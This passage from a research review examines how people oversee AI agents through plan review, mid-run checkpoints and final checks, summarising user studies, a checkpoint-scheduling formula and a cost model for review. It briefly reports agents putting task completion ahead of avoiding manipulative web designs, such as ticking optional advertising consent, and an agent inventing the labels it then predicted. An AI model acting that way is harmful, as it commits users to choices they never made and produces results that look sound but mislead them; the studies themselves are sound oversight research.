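The benefit of reviewing plans, beyond the agent's own questions, therefore depends on how many gaps the agent misses. Suppose 20 of every 100 requests lack something important. At the rates in *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 with the strong prompt would ask about 16 of the 20, miss about four, and ask unnecessarily about two of the other 80. A user who reviewed all 100 plans could catch the four it missed, if the plans stated the agent's assumptions. With the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 would miss about nine, and Qwen 3 Coder would miss all 20. It would make sense to improve the agent's questions before asking the user to read every plan.

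Using another model to look for unstated assumptions is not yet a reliable alternative. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, removed requirements from documents describing software projects, then asked eight models to find where the finished code did something the documents no longer specified. One removed requirement was a rule for scoring unanswered questions, and the choice of rule could reverse a ranking of AI models. The best F1 score, which falls with both missed findings and false alarms, was 0.56 out of 1, even with a tool that organised the evidence. A user reviewing a short plan would have even less to go on than these models, which could examine the finished code, because many such details would never appear in the plan.

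No published study appears to compare plan review directly with clarifying questions. Mozannar and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues tested the two together, while *Ambig-SWE* and *Ask or Assume?* tested questions without plan review. In *Curiosity by Design* (2025), real users strongly preferred a coding assistant that asked questions, but that doesn't show that the resulting code was better. *LHAW* (2026) already has much of what a direct comparison would need. It removes information from long tasks in a controlled way and lets the agent decide whether to question a simulated user. Researchers could add a condition in which the agent shows a plan instead, and use real people for at least some of the tasks.

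A product can use both methods. The spreadsheet prototype never repeats a question the user has skipped. If it still needs the information, it makes an assumption and includes it in the plan, where the user can change it. The plan modes in Claude Code and Cursor, by contrast, require an answer to every question, according to Kumar and colleagues. The prototype lets users skip questions they don't care about, but they have to read the plan to find out what the agent assumed.

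## When users make a sound plan worse

Users often know more than the agent about what they want but less about what the agent needs to do it, so they can easily damage a plan while trying to improve it. In He and colleagues' experiment, the agent's success at setting alarms fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit a plan that was already correct.

### Four kinds of harmful edit

In a hypothetical example, the owner of a small firm asks an agent to email a reminder to every customer with an invoice more than 30 days overdue, except those who dispute the bill. The agent can read and update the accounts, open files and send email.

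| Step | Agent's plan | Plan after the owner's edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List all invoices more than 30 days overdue | Unchanged |
| 2 | Remove customers with an open dispute, using the complaints spreadsheet | Remove customers with an open dispute |
| 3 | Email a reminder to each remaining customer | Unchanged |
| 4 | Mark those customers as reminded in the accounts | Unchanged |

The owner deletes the last four words of step 2 because they look unnecessary to someone who knows where the firm keeps its complaints. The new plan is shorter and reads just as well, but the agent now searches the accounts, finds no disputes because the firm doesn't record them there, and sends reminders to people who are contesting their bills.

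The owner could have spoiled the same plan in three other ways:

- **Adding a step for which the agent has no tool.** The owner adds "phone anyone who owes more than £1,000". The agent can't make calls, so it might stop, skip the step or send those customers a second email. A step like this led the agent to request the TV repair twice in He and colleagues' experiment.
- **Changing a correct order.** The owner moves step 4 ahead of step 3 to get the paperwork out of the way. If the email system fails halfway through, the accounts will show reminders that nobody received.
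- **Narrowing the goal by mistake.** The owner changes "all invoices" to "this year's invoices" because those are the ones on their mind. Customers with the oldest debts never hear from the firm.

The narrowed goal may be the hardest of these to discover later, because the agent can follow the plan perfectly and every email it sends will be correct. An impossible step is more likely to produce an error message.

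A rating of plan quality can help a team sort harmful edits, but it doesn't measure how much harm they do. The owner's edited plan would still score 4 out of 5 on He and colleagues' scale, even though the missing detail upsets the customers the owner wanted to leave alone.

Being asked to review a plan suggests that it has faults, even when it has none, and a plan in ordinary language looks like something anyone could improve. In the experiment, the small bonus for high-quality plans may also have encouraged people to make unnecessary changes.

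### What professionals noticed in a plan

One might expect reviewers with more expertise to make better edits. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 professionals at a large technology company, five each from data science, design, product management and software engineering. As part of a two-hour session, they edited an agent's plan without AI help.

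The plan was to analyze which employees used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and whether using it was related to time spent in meetings and on email. The researchers had planted five defects in the plan. Participants then reviewed a finished analysis with the same five defects and three others, and wrote the prompt they would give the agent next.

| Planted defect | People who caught it in the plan | People who caught it in the finished analysis |
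|---|---|---|
| Leaves out employees who never used Copilot, so nobody can calculate an adoption rate | 12 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Measures adoption only by days of use | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Compares departments but ignores seniority | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Treats any correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion | 4 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Shows correlations to stakeholders as a bar chart | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

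On average, people caught about two of the five defects in the plan. They caught fewer in the finished analysis (28 catches in total, compared with 39 in the plan), which is mildly encouraging for plan review. However, they had edited the plan first, so some may not have bothered to repeat a criticism.

One of the researchers scored the edits by looking for words that addressed each planted defect. New mistakes carried no penalty, so someone could have fixed two defects, introduced three and still scored two out of five. The scores also don't show whether the edited plans would have led to better analyses. The study is good evidence that professionals overlook flaws, but it can't show how often they spoil sound plans.

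The study by Ma and colleagues also provides little evidence on whether expertise or trust leads to better edits. They classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on how participants rated their own data-science experience and skills, and measured trust with four questions about relying on AI, but they report catch rates only for all 20 people together. They do describe differences between professions, so a reviewer's job may affect which flaws they find. Designers questioned the purpose of the work and looked at the visuals, product managers asked who the report was for, and data scientists and engineers examined the method first.

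The results for expertise and trust come from a separate task. Participants spent 30 minutes using an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, but the data didn't record who had left. When given the task in a single prompt, the agent invented the departures from the same columns it then used to predict them, so the model seemed about 90% accurate but had learned nothing about real departures.

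Fifteen people produced a trained model, and 11 of the models had this fault. None of those 11 people noticed it, including four experts. Experts did understand their own work better than novices, scoring 51% on average against 22%. Their analyses were also slightly more valid (59% against 50%), but with so few people that gap could easily be chance. Participants who trusted AI more were much more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was not measurably better, so a reviewer's confidence in an edit is a poor reason to accept it.

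Ma and colleagues present these findings as hypotheses for larger studies. They also warn that editing a plan alone may not predict how well someone works with an agent.

### Prompts that make reviewers think harder

Software can also make people stop and think before they approve a plan, using features that researchers call cognitive forcing functions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two of them in an online experiment with 214 people. Each person reviewed an AI's plan and the draft based on it for each of five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or reorganising the minutes of a meeting. Three of the five plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft, and the other two were sound.

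After rating how ready the work was, participants did one of the following:

- 60 people clicked a button to continue.
- 45 people chose at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed in writing it.
- 50 people picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- 59 people answered the assumptions prompt and then the what-if prompt.

They then rated the work again and wrote feedback for the AI. The researchers checked whether the feedback identified the planted error or correctly reported no error.

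Overreliance here means accepting work that contains an error. It was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with the what-if prompt, a significant difference, but no prompt differed significantly from the plain button. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance, but their main comparison shows only that it led to less overreliance than the what-if prompt, which may have increased it compared with the plain button.

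The assumptions group was the most accurate in the main results but the least accurate in the paper's appendix, which adjusts for differences between tasks and people. The adjusted accuracy was 33% for that group and 52% for the group with no prompt. The adjusted figures also reverse the results by task, making people appear better at judging flawed work than sound work. The most likely explanation is that the adjusted analysis counted wrong answers as right. If so, the assumptions prompt may have helped more than the main comparison suggests, but the published figures are too inconsistent to rely on.

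The prompts didn't seem to take much effort. Overall workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups, and people found the assumptions prompt less mentally demanding than the two prompts together. These ratings don't show how much of the user's time a prompt would add to each review. People rated using both prompts as the most helpful, even though it did not significantly reduce overreliance.

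There was no sign here that a prompt encouraging criticism led people to find imaginary faults in a sound plan. People wrongly rejected sound work least often with the assumptions prompt and most often with no prompt, although these differences could be due to chance.

The experiment did not measure final quality. The plans and drafts were the same for everyone, and the AI did not revise them in response to feedback. Participants had also seen the draft before they answered the prompts, which users can't do when they review a plan before a run. In separate interviews with 12 people, only four read the plan before the draft.

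### When people add to an AI's performance

Research on other kinds of work with AI suggests that a person's involvement can help or harm, depending on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' $g$, roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' averages.

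People working with AI did better than people working alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than the better of the two working alone ($g = -0.23$). Combining them gave worse results than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two ($g = -0.54$), and better results than either alone when the person was ($g = 0.46$).

Two tasks from one of these experiments show the pattern. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

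The same reasoning can explain how review makes a good agent's results worse. Suppose that 10 of 100 plans are flawed and a user repairs five of them. If the user also spoils five of the 90 sound plans, the benefit disappears.

Later work on generative AI found a similar overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI ($g = -0.35$). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies didn't test the AI alone. The researchers checked only a small part of the agents' work, so some of the underlying data may be wrong.

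Most of the results in the 2024 analysis came from decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. Plan review resembles these tasks in that the AI makes a proposal and the person has the final say, as in more than 95% of the systems analyzed. Reviewers also have the same problem of knowing when to overrule the AI.

Someone editing a plan can change one word or add a step that nobody anticipated. That is closer to what Vaccaro and colleagues call a creation task, in which people produce something open-ended, than to choosing between two answers. Combinations of people and AI did better on creation tasks ($g = 0.19$) than on decision tasks ($g = -0.27$), although the gain on creation tasks came from just 34 results and was not clearly different from zero.

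Plans differ from both kinds of task in two other ways. First, the agent still has to carry out the plan, so it may recover from a bad edit or fail despite a good one. Second, the user may be the only person who knows what the right result is. For example, the right holiday depends on the user's preferences, which the agent can't look up, whereas a bird's species is the same whoever classifies it. The losses in these analyses are therefore a better guide to edits about how the agent should work than to edits about what the user wants.

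### Ways to prevent harmful edits

Most of the obvious remedies have little direct evidence behind them. In the table, "untested" means that none of the plan-editing experiments above compared people with and without the remedy.

| Remedy | Harmful edit it could catch | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show the tools available to the agent | A step the agent can't carry out | Untested, and people spoiled plans even with a list available |
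| Preview the effect of an edit | A missing detail or tool | Untested |
| Let the agent object to an edit | A narrowed goal or wrong order | Untested |
| Allow undo | An accidental deletion | Untested, though users asked for it |
| Let users edit only goals and preferences | A missing detail or tool, or a wrong order | Indirect and weak |

All the plan editors in He and colleagues' study had access to a list of the agent's actions, so the study can't show whether the list helped. Editors also had to choose to open the list, whereas they would see the preview of predicted actions that the researchers suggest without having to open it. If the preview also flagged any step without a matching action, it would flag the phone call in the invoice example right away.

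A preview could also run some of the plan's steps, but only those with no lasting effect, such as searches. If the owner saw that step 2 now removed no customers, they might realise that something was missing. Running these steps would take extra time.

To catch a narrowed goal, the agent has to compare the edited plan with the original request. It could point out, for example, that the new plan leaves out last year's invoices and ask whether the owner meant that. The user should be able to overrule the agent, because they may have changed their mind. If the agent raises no objection, it may have missed the problem. In the employee task, one participant had agents criticise each other's work, and another asked the agent whether it had met all the requirements. Both analyses were complete, but neither check found the circular predictions.

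Undo is easy to build, but it only helps people who realise they have made a mistake. The owner in the example deleted those four words on purpose. Showing the changes next to the original might prompt a second look. Ma and colleagues' participants edited with change tracking switched on, but nobody edited without it for comparison. Undoing an edit to the plan also can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

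A more restrictive option is to divide the work, so that the user can change the deadline, budget or list of customers but not the agent's technical instructions. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. That finding was exploratory, and the experiments differed in many other ways. Their 2024 analysis included only three experiments in which the researchers divided the work in advance, and the apparent benefit could easily have been due to chance. Dividing the work wouldn't stop the owner from narrowing the goal to this year's invoices, and it would prevent a knowledgeable user from fixing a technical flaw.

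## Checking during or after the run: completion time and error recovery

A user can read a plan closely, introduce no errors into it and still end up with the wrong ticket, because some mistakes arise only after the agent starts work. Catching these mistakes requires checkpoints during the run or a check at the end. Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches with 48 people and found that checkpoints cut average completion time by 13.54%. Most of the time saved was on tasks with errors early in the run, and checkpoints slightly lengthened tasks with late errors.

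A check saves time only if the user notices the mistake. In two later studies, people judging finished work missed about half or more of the errors without extra help from the software, and sometimes even with it.

### How people recover from an agent's mistake

Zhou and colleagues started with a study of eight people. Each gave commercial agents five tasks: planning a trip, filling a shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and cooking in the video game Overcooked. The participants checked every step of the first task and only the end result of the other four.

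Seven of the eight participants disliked waiting until the end to check the agent's work. One of the agents let users take over its screen at any time, but six participants said they were still unsure when to look. Checking everything was no better, and one participant said that if they had to do that, "I'd rather do it myself."

Whatever the task, people usually went through the four stages of error recovery described earlier: confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. To diagnose a mistake, they skimmed the whole history, then went back to the first step and worked forward until they found it. After they told the agent what to fix, it replanned and repeated everything from the faulty step onwards.

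All 40 trials reached confirmation, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction. An early mistake takes a long time to fix under an end check because the agent has to repeat nearly the whole task. But recovery can be quicker. In two of the invoice trials, people downloaded the spreadsheet and fixed it by hand, since the errors were small and nothing else depended on them.

Checking can also fail. In three Overcooked trials, participants saw that something had gone wrong but never found the first mistake, because they had expected the agent to correct it later.

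### The 48-person comparison

The main experiment used three of these task types: shopping, image editing and Overcooked. Each participant did each type twice, once with a check at the end and once with checkpoints chosen using a mathematical model. The two versions had different content but an error in the same place. The errors came from real agent failures, such as not replacing an out-of-stock item.

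| Task | Steps | Seconds with end check | Seconds with checkpoints | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 272.9 | 225.3 | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 233.3 | 215.9 | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 313.5 | 264.5 | 15.6% |

Checkpoints reduced mean completion time across all tasks from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. Their effect depended more on when the error came than on the type of task. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, they added 4.5%, because the user had already stopped to approve correct work and the agent had little to redo.

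Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the checkpoints to the end check, and 77% disagreed that the checkpoints disrupted the task. But participants wanted fewer checks on tasks they thought were easy, including shopping, where agents often failed.

Checkpoints would save less time in ordinary use if the agent made fewer mistakes than it did in the study. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, including every trial in the paired comparison. By the researchers' own accuracy estimates, about a third of real runs would have had no errors, and checkpoints can only slow those runs down. If checkpoints add 10 seconds to an error-free run, roughly what they added when the error came late, they would save time on average only when more than about one run in five contained an error.

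The environment was also simulated, with participants seeing prepared screenshots. When they marked a step as wrong, the agent redid the rest without needing an explanation. Zhou and colleagues assumed the agent took 20 seconds per shopping step and 10 seconds per step on the other tasks. Seven trials at the reported average would last more than 25 minutes, but the sessions took about 15, so the reported times probably include agent working time that participants didn't sit through. A faster agent would reduce the benefit of catching errors early.

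Most of the saving was in the agent's working time, which made up 78% of the total, compared with 13% for confirmation and 9% for diagnosis. Checkpoints reduced diagnosis time by 17% and redoing by 22%, but increased confirmation time by an amount that Zhou and colleagues don't report. If the 22% refers to all of the agent's working time, as best fits the totals, attention time rose by roughly 12 seconds per task even though elapsed time fell. That is worthwhile for someone who is waiting for the result, but may not be for someone who has gone to do something else, especially since the agent would sit idle at each checkpoint until they came back.

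This experiment did not test plan review or confirmation of every step. The 29% saving does not show that plan review, which comes even earlier than the first checkpoint, would also save time. The early errors were execution errors, like applying the wrong mask to an image, and a user reading the plan would not have seen them.

### How to decide where the checkpoints go

The model looks for the schedule with the lowest expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step $i$ and the next checkpoint is after step $j$. The expected time from there to a correct finish is

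$$T[i,j] = c_j + P_{ij}\,T^*_j + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} Q_m\left(D_m + f_m + R_m + T^*_{m-1}\right)$$

The terms follow what the user does:

- $c_j$ is the time to confirm the work at step $j$.
- $P_{ij}$ is the probability that every step since $i$ is correct, found by multiplying the steps' success probabilities. In that case, the user continues from $j$.
- $Q_m$ is the probability that the first error is at step $m$, meaning that the steps before it succeeded and this one failed.
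- $D_m$ is the time to inspect each step from $i+1$ to $m$, $f_m$ the time to explain the correction, and $R_m$ the agent's time to redo steps $m$ to $j$.
- $T^*$ is the lowest expected time from a given step, using the best choice of next checkpoint.

The formula leaves out the agent's first attempt at each step, which takes the same time under any schedule. Zhou and colleagues also drop the correction time $f_m$ when they compare schedules, because the user has to correct every error no matter when they find it.

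The calculation works backwards from the end of the task. Take the last step of their five-step example, which succeeds with probability 0.85. Confirming, inspecting and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The user always spends one unit on the final check. With probability 0.15 the step is wrong, so the user spends one unit finding the error, the agent spends one redoing the step, and they are back where they started:

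$$T = 1 + 0.15(2 + T)$$

Collecting the terms gives $0.85T = 1.3$, so $T$ is about 1.53.

The step before it also succeeds with probability 0.85. If the user checks after each of these two steps, the expected time is twice 1.53, or 3.06. With a single check after both, there are two ways to fail. The first of the two steps may be wrong, which costs one unit of inspection and two of redoing. Or the first may be right and the second wrong (probability 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275), which costs two units of inspection and one of redoing, and leaves only the last step to finish:

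$$T = 1 + 0.15(3 + T) + 0.1275(3 + 1.53)$$

This comes to about 2.39, so it is better to skip the check between the two steps. Zhou and colleagues reach the same schedule.

An extra checkpoint pays for itself when it prevents enough redoing. Suppose it comes after $a$ steps with $b$ more to follow, each step succeeds with probability $p$, and redoing one takes $r$ seconds. On average, the user will have to correct $a(1-p)/p$ errors in the first part. Without the checkpoint, the agent would have to redo all $b$ later steps after each of those errors, so the expected saving in redoing is

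$$ab\,\frac{1-p}{p}\,r$$

The paper's appendix describes a 16-step image-editing task in which each step succeeds 91% of the time and takes 10 seconds to redo. A check halfway through takes 10 seconds and saves about 8 × 8 × 0.099 × 10 = 63 seconds of redoing, so it is clearly worthwhile. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the check saves only about 6 seconds of redoing and 2 of diagnosis, less than the 10 seconds it takes, so the user might as well wait until the end to check.

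A halfway check can become worthwhile again when steps take longer to redo. At 99% accuracy and 30 seconds per step, it saves about 19 seconds of redoing. The number of steps matters even more, because the saving grows with its square. On a 100-step task with 99% accuracy and 10-second steps, a halfway check would save over four minutes. More accurate agents therefore need fewer checkpoints on the same task, but not necessarily on longer ones.

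The success rate of each step is often unknown. Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating it from benchmark results at first and updating the estimate as the agent works. The estimate is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, where $\alpha$ counts successes and $\beta$ counts failures, with starting values from the benchmark. An agent would then ask for frequent checks on unfamiliar work and fewer as it built up a record.

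The model's most doubtful assumption is that the user sees every error at a checkpoint. It also treats everything before an approved checkpoint as correct, so a user who misses a mistake there and notices a problem later will look for the cause in the wrong part of the run. The model further assumes that results are plainly right or wrong, and it counts only lost time. A wrong payment does more harm than the loss of the seconds needed to redo it, so Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's accuracy.

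### What the simulations add

The appendix compares the model's schedule with schedules that place checks at random, using 5,000 simulated runs of each and the accuracy and timings from the user experiment. With very few checks, a lot of work had to be redone, and with checks at almost every step, confirmation took too long. The model's schedule took slightly less time than the best random one, which had the same number of checks. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing a sensible number of checks, and only a little from their exact placement.

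No people took part in these simulations, and the simulated user never overlooked an error or got tired. The results show that the schedule works well if the model's assumptions hold.

Other simulations changed one assumption at a time in the 16-step task. When four steps were less reliable, succeeding 75% of the time, the model put more checks among them. When later checks took longer, it spread the checks out. As accuracy rose from 60% to 99%, the number of checks fell to one, at the end. Zhou and colleagues report checks after nearly every step at 70% accuracy or below. But with the same timings, the published formula favours one check every two steps over one per step, even at 60%, so anyone building a scheduler should test it on a small example first.

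### Whether users notice the mistake

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The first appears to be the source of the earlier aquarium example. Its users could edit the plan, watch the run and inspect the result, yet 10 of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. In six of those 10, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them reached the right total. Another participant ordered a pizza with extras and believed a log that listed three items in the cart, when the browser showed two.

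In the second study, people judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's process, a short text cited evidence for the answer, and a checklist set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants judged 57% of answers correctly with the flowchart, 63% with the text and 77% with the checklist, but the checklist took the longest. The tasks differed between the summaries, so easier questions may explain some of the gap.

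Several people who accepted wrong answers explained that the process looked reasonable, and one wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical." This is a concern for plan review because someone who has already approved a plan may be especially likely to reason this way, though the study didn't test that.

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into Magentic-UI's record of the run and linked each requirement to the relevant screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with this version and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong.

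| Measure | Ordinary record | Record with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Seconds per answer | 233 | 221 |
| Seconds per answer, when the user caught an error | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People who caught an error did so about 41 seconds faster with the checklist. But the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either the checklist or the ordinary record. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the ordinary record. With the checklist, people were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

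The researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick whenever the agent claimed to have met it, even if the claim was false. An independent check of the result might have worked better. The study had only 12 participants, so even the difference in speed is uncertain.

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference. The researchers turned the record of each finished run into a diagram showing the steps and how information passed from one to the next. Twenty regular users of AI agents judged whether runs had succeeded, sometimes with the diagram and sometimes with only the chat, the progress list and the output. They were right in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of 23 without it, a statistically significant difference.

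| What was wrong | Correct judgements without diagram | Correct judgements with diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepted a fictional place in a job applicant's CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Request swapped the destinations of two groups of articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Request left out a separate list of non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Agent saved old customer reviews again along with new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

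The diagram was most useful when the mistake changed its shape. Reviewers could see from a missing branch that nothing had gone to the third sheet, but a fictional place name looked the same as a real one. Reviewers also did better when they compared sources. Those who cross-checked the diagram against the request or the output were right in 11 of 13 sessions, while those who had no diagram and looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10. Reviewers chose how to check, so careful people may simply have been more likely to cross-check.

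Every run in the study contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have got a perfect score. The experiment therefore can't show whether the diagram also led people to reject good work. Wu and colleagues don't report how long the reviews took.

Two of the four errors were already in the request. A user could have caught them before the run if the plan had shown which articles would go where, or had listed only two sheets when the user wanted three. Participants had not written these requests, though, so people checking their own requests might do better or worse.

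### Pages designed to mislead

Some problems come from the websites an agent visits. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 "dark patterns", page designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Examples include pre-ticked boxes and details hidden until late in a purchase. In one test, an agent running on GPT-4o was supposed to subscribe to a content creator, but it also agreed to personalised advertising because the wording made this seem necessary.

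The researchers first tested six agents, then compared the best of them with people working alone and with people supervising the agent. Supervisors could watch each action, take over and hand control back. The agents often failed to recognise manipulative designs, and even when they did, they tended to put finishing the task first. People working alone fell for some of these designs out of habit or by taking mental shortcuts.

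Supervision helped agents avoid more of the dark patterns, but not all of them. Supervising was also demanding, and supervisors' attention narrowed as they followed the agent, so they could more easily miss something elsewhere on the page. The agents ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may resist dark patterns better, but the difficulty of supervising is less likely to have changed.

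A plan that includes "subscribe to the creator" doesn't show the advertising box. The user could add "don't agree to anything optional" during plan review, but the agent can obey only if it recognises what is optional. It is better to check just before the agent submits the form, when every ticked box is visible. That takes much less attention than watching the whole run.

### Making mistakes reversible

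Instead of catching a mistake in advance, a system can make it easy to undo. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype called TaskVM that lets users specify results instead of steps. If someone asks an agent to postpone a meeting by a day, TaskVM lists the values that should change, such as the calendar entry, and those that must stay the same, such as a flight booking. An ordinary plan can omit the flight booking because the agent doesn't intend to change it. Next to these values, TaskVM shows what the applications currently display. It uses a separate model call to inspect the screen before marking the task as complete.

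TaskVM also sorts actions by how far the agent can undo them:

- **Reversible:** the agent can restore what was there before, for example by clearing a draft.
- **Compensatable:** the agent can't remove the effect but can counteract it, for example by sending a correction after a mistaken message.
- **Irreversible:** nothing the agent does will restore the original state, as with a completed payment.

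Before a rollback, the user sees which steps it will reverse and which effects will remain.

In one study, 37 people each used both TaskVM and a chat interface. The agent's behaviour came from recordings, so both interfaces showed the same kinds of run and the same errors. Partway through, a change, such as a colleague editing a record, required the participant to step in.

| Measure | TaskVM | Chat |
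|---|---|---|
| Feeling of control over recovery (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 4.63 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.54 | 4.36 |
| People who used rollback | 11 | 2 |
| Correct interventions when first scored | 12 of 35 | 12 of 35 |
| Correct interventions at the end of the task | 18 of 35 | 18 of 35 |
| Median seconds to intervene | 85.3 | 65.7 |

The differences in control and trust were statistically significant, but the difference in time was not. People felt better able to recover from errors with TaskVM and used rollback more, but they made no more correct interventions.

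Even the equal success rates are hard to interpret. At the end of the task, 18 people had succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with chat, one with neither, and nobody with both. If success with one interface were unrelated to success with the other, nine or ten people should have succeeded with both. Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to individual behaviour, but the way they assigned or scored the tasks seems a more likely cause. The study is therefore weak evidence that the two interfaces work equally well.

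In a separate automated test on 36 tasks, TaskVM met every requirement on 21, compared with 18 for an agent without it and 17 for an agent that first wrote a plan for itself. All three used GPT-5.6 Sol. TaskVM took 2.2 times as long as the agent without a plan, partly because of its repeated checks. In the six cases that called for restoring an earlier state, TaskVM succeeded four times and the other two agents never did. Its undo feature is still too unreliable to replace approval for anything important.

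### When to catch which mistakes

No study has compared plan review, checkpoints and a final check on the same tasks. The best time to look for a mistake depends on when the user can first see it and how much harm or extra work would result from leaving it until later.

| Mistake | Best time to catch it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The request or plan leaves out something the user wants | Before the run | The user can see it already, and the agent may otherwise have to redo everything |
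| The agent will pay before checking that the rest of the task is possible | Before the run | The order of the steps is in the plan |
| The agent picks the wrong date, route or hotel | During the run, before it acts on the choice | The options don't exist when the user reads the plan |
| A page adds a charge or asks for consent | During the run, before the agent submits the form | The plan can't show it |
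| An early step goes wrong and later steps depend on it | During the run, soon after that step | Waiting means redoing the later steps |
| A chart has the wrong title or a short list has the wrong order | After the run | The user can see it at a glance and fix it cheaply |
| The output looks right, but the agent skipped a filter | After the run, using a record of the steps | The output alone may not show it |

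Some of these checks require only a short pause. If the agent is collecting prices for 50 products in the same way, the user could check the first two or three and then let it finish. The user would have actual results to judge, and would catch a mistake in the method before the agent repeated it for the rest.

Undo can replace prior approval if the user is likely to notice the mistake while it can still be reversed, the reversal restores everything that matters, and nobody else has acted on the wrong result in the meantime. In the Amsterdam example, the agent needn't ask before adding flights to the calendar, since the user can delete a wrong entry. A free cancellation period makes a ticket reversible too, but only if the user reads the booking before the deadline. A non-refundable ticket needs approval with the actual flight and price on the screen, even if the user has already approved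 "book the cheapest" in a plan.

Compensatable actions are harder to judge. If an agent sends payment reminders to customers who dispute their bills, the firm can apologise in a second email, but the customers have still read the first. The firm could avoid this by having the agent save the reminders as drafts, which is reversible, and checking the recipients before sending them. The user then approves one batch of finished emails instead of every step that produced them.

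Undoing an agent's work doesn't recover the time spent on it. If an agent spends three hours reorganising copies of files in the wrong way, the user can delete the copies without lasting harm but still has to wait for another run. In that case, the user doesn't need to approve the plan beforehand for safety, but reviewing it could still be worth a few minutes if that makes a wasted run less likely.

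## Calculating and testing whether review repays its time

Reviewing a plan is worthwhile if it takes less time than the increase in success rate multiplied by the time a failure wastes. With invented but plausible values, review raises the success rate by about nine percentage points. If a failure wastes half an hour, that justifies spending just under three minutes on review. But if the same people review plans from an agent that rarely writes a flawed one, they lower its success rate, so the review isn't worth doing even if it takes no time.

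Published studies give only rough values for the formula, so a team that wants an answer for its own agent has to run a trial. The trial needs about 375 tasks in each group to detect a ten-point improvement.

### How review changes task success

The formula uses five quantities:

- $q$, the share of the agent's first plans that are flawed
- $d$, the share of flawed plans that the user repairs
- $h$, the share of sound plans that the user damages
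- $s_1$, the agent's success rate after a sound plan
- $s_0$, its success rate after a flawed plan

Without review, the agent's overall success rate is $(1-q)s_1 + qs_0$. Review turns a share $qd$ of all plans from flawed to sound, and a share $(1-q)h$ from sound to flawed. Each of these plans gains or loses $s_1 - s_0$ in its chance of success, so the overall rate changes by

$$D = (s_1-s_0)\,[\,qd-(1-q)h\,]$$

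Suppose a firm gives an agent 1,000 tasks, with $q = 0.30$, $d = 0.50$, $h = 0.05$, $s_1 = 0.90$ and $s_0 = 0.10$. The agent writes 300 flawed plans, and users repair 150 of them but damage 35 of the 700 sound plans. Review therefore adds a net 115 sound plans, each 80 percentage points more likely to succeed than a flawed one, so 92 more tasks succeed. The success rate rises by 9.2 percentage points, from 66% to 75.2%.

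If review lowers the failure rate by $D$, each failure wastes $C$ minutes, and review takes $t$ minutes, then review saves time overall when $DC > t$. With $D = 0.092$ and 30 minutes wasted per failure, review prevents a loss of 0.092 × 30, or about 2.8 minutes per task. Users who read and edit a plan in two minutes therefore save a little time, while those who take five minutes lose time.

If the firm switches to an agent whose first plans are flawed only 5% of the time, users repair 25 of its 50 flawed plans but damage about 48 of its 950 sound ones. Review lowers the success rate by 1.8 percentage points, no matter how quickly users read the plans.

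The gain is zero when

$$q = \frac{h}{d+h}$$

which is about 9% in this example. The cost of a failure doesn't affect this break-even rate. Below it, review causes more failures than it prevents, so expensive failures make the review more harmful, not more worthwhile.

Once reading time counts too, the agent has to write flawed plans more often before review pays:

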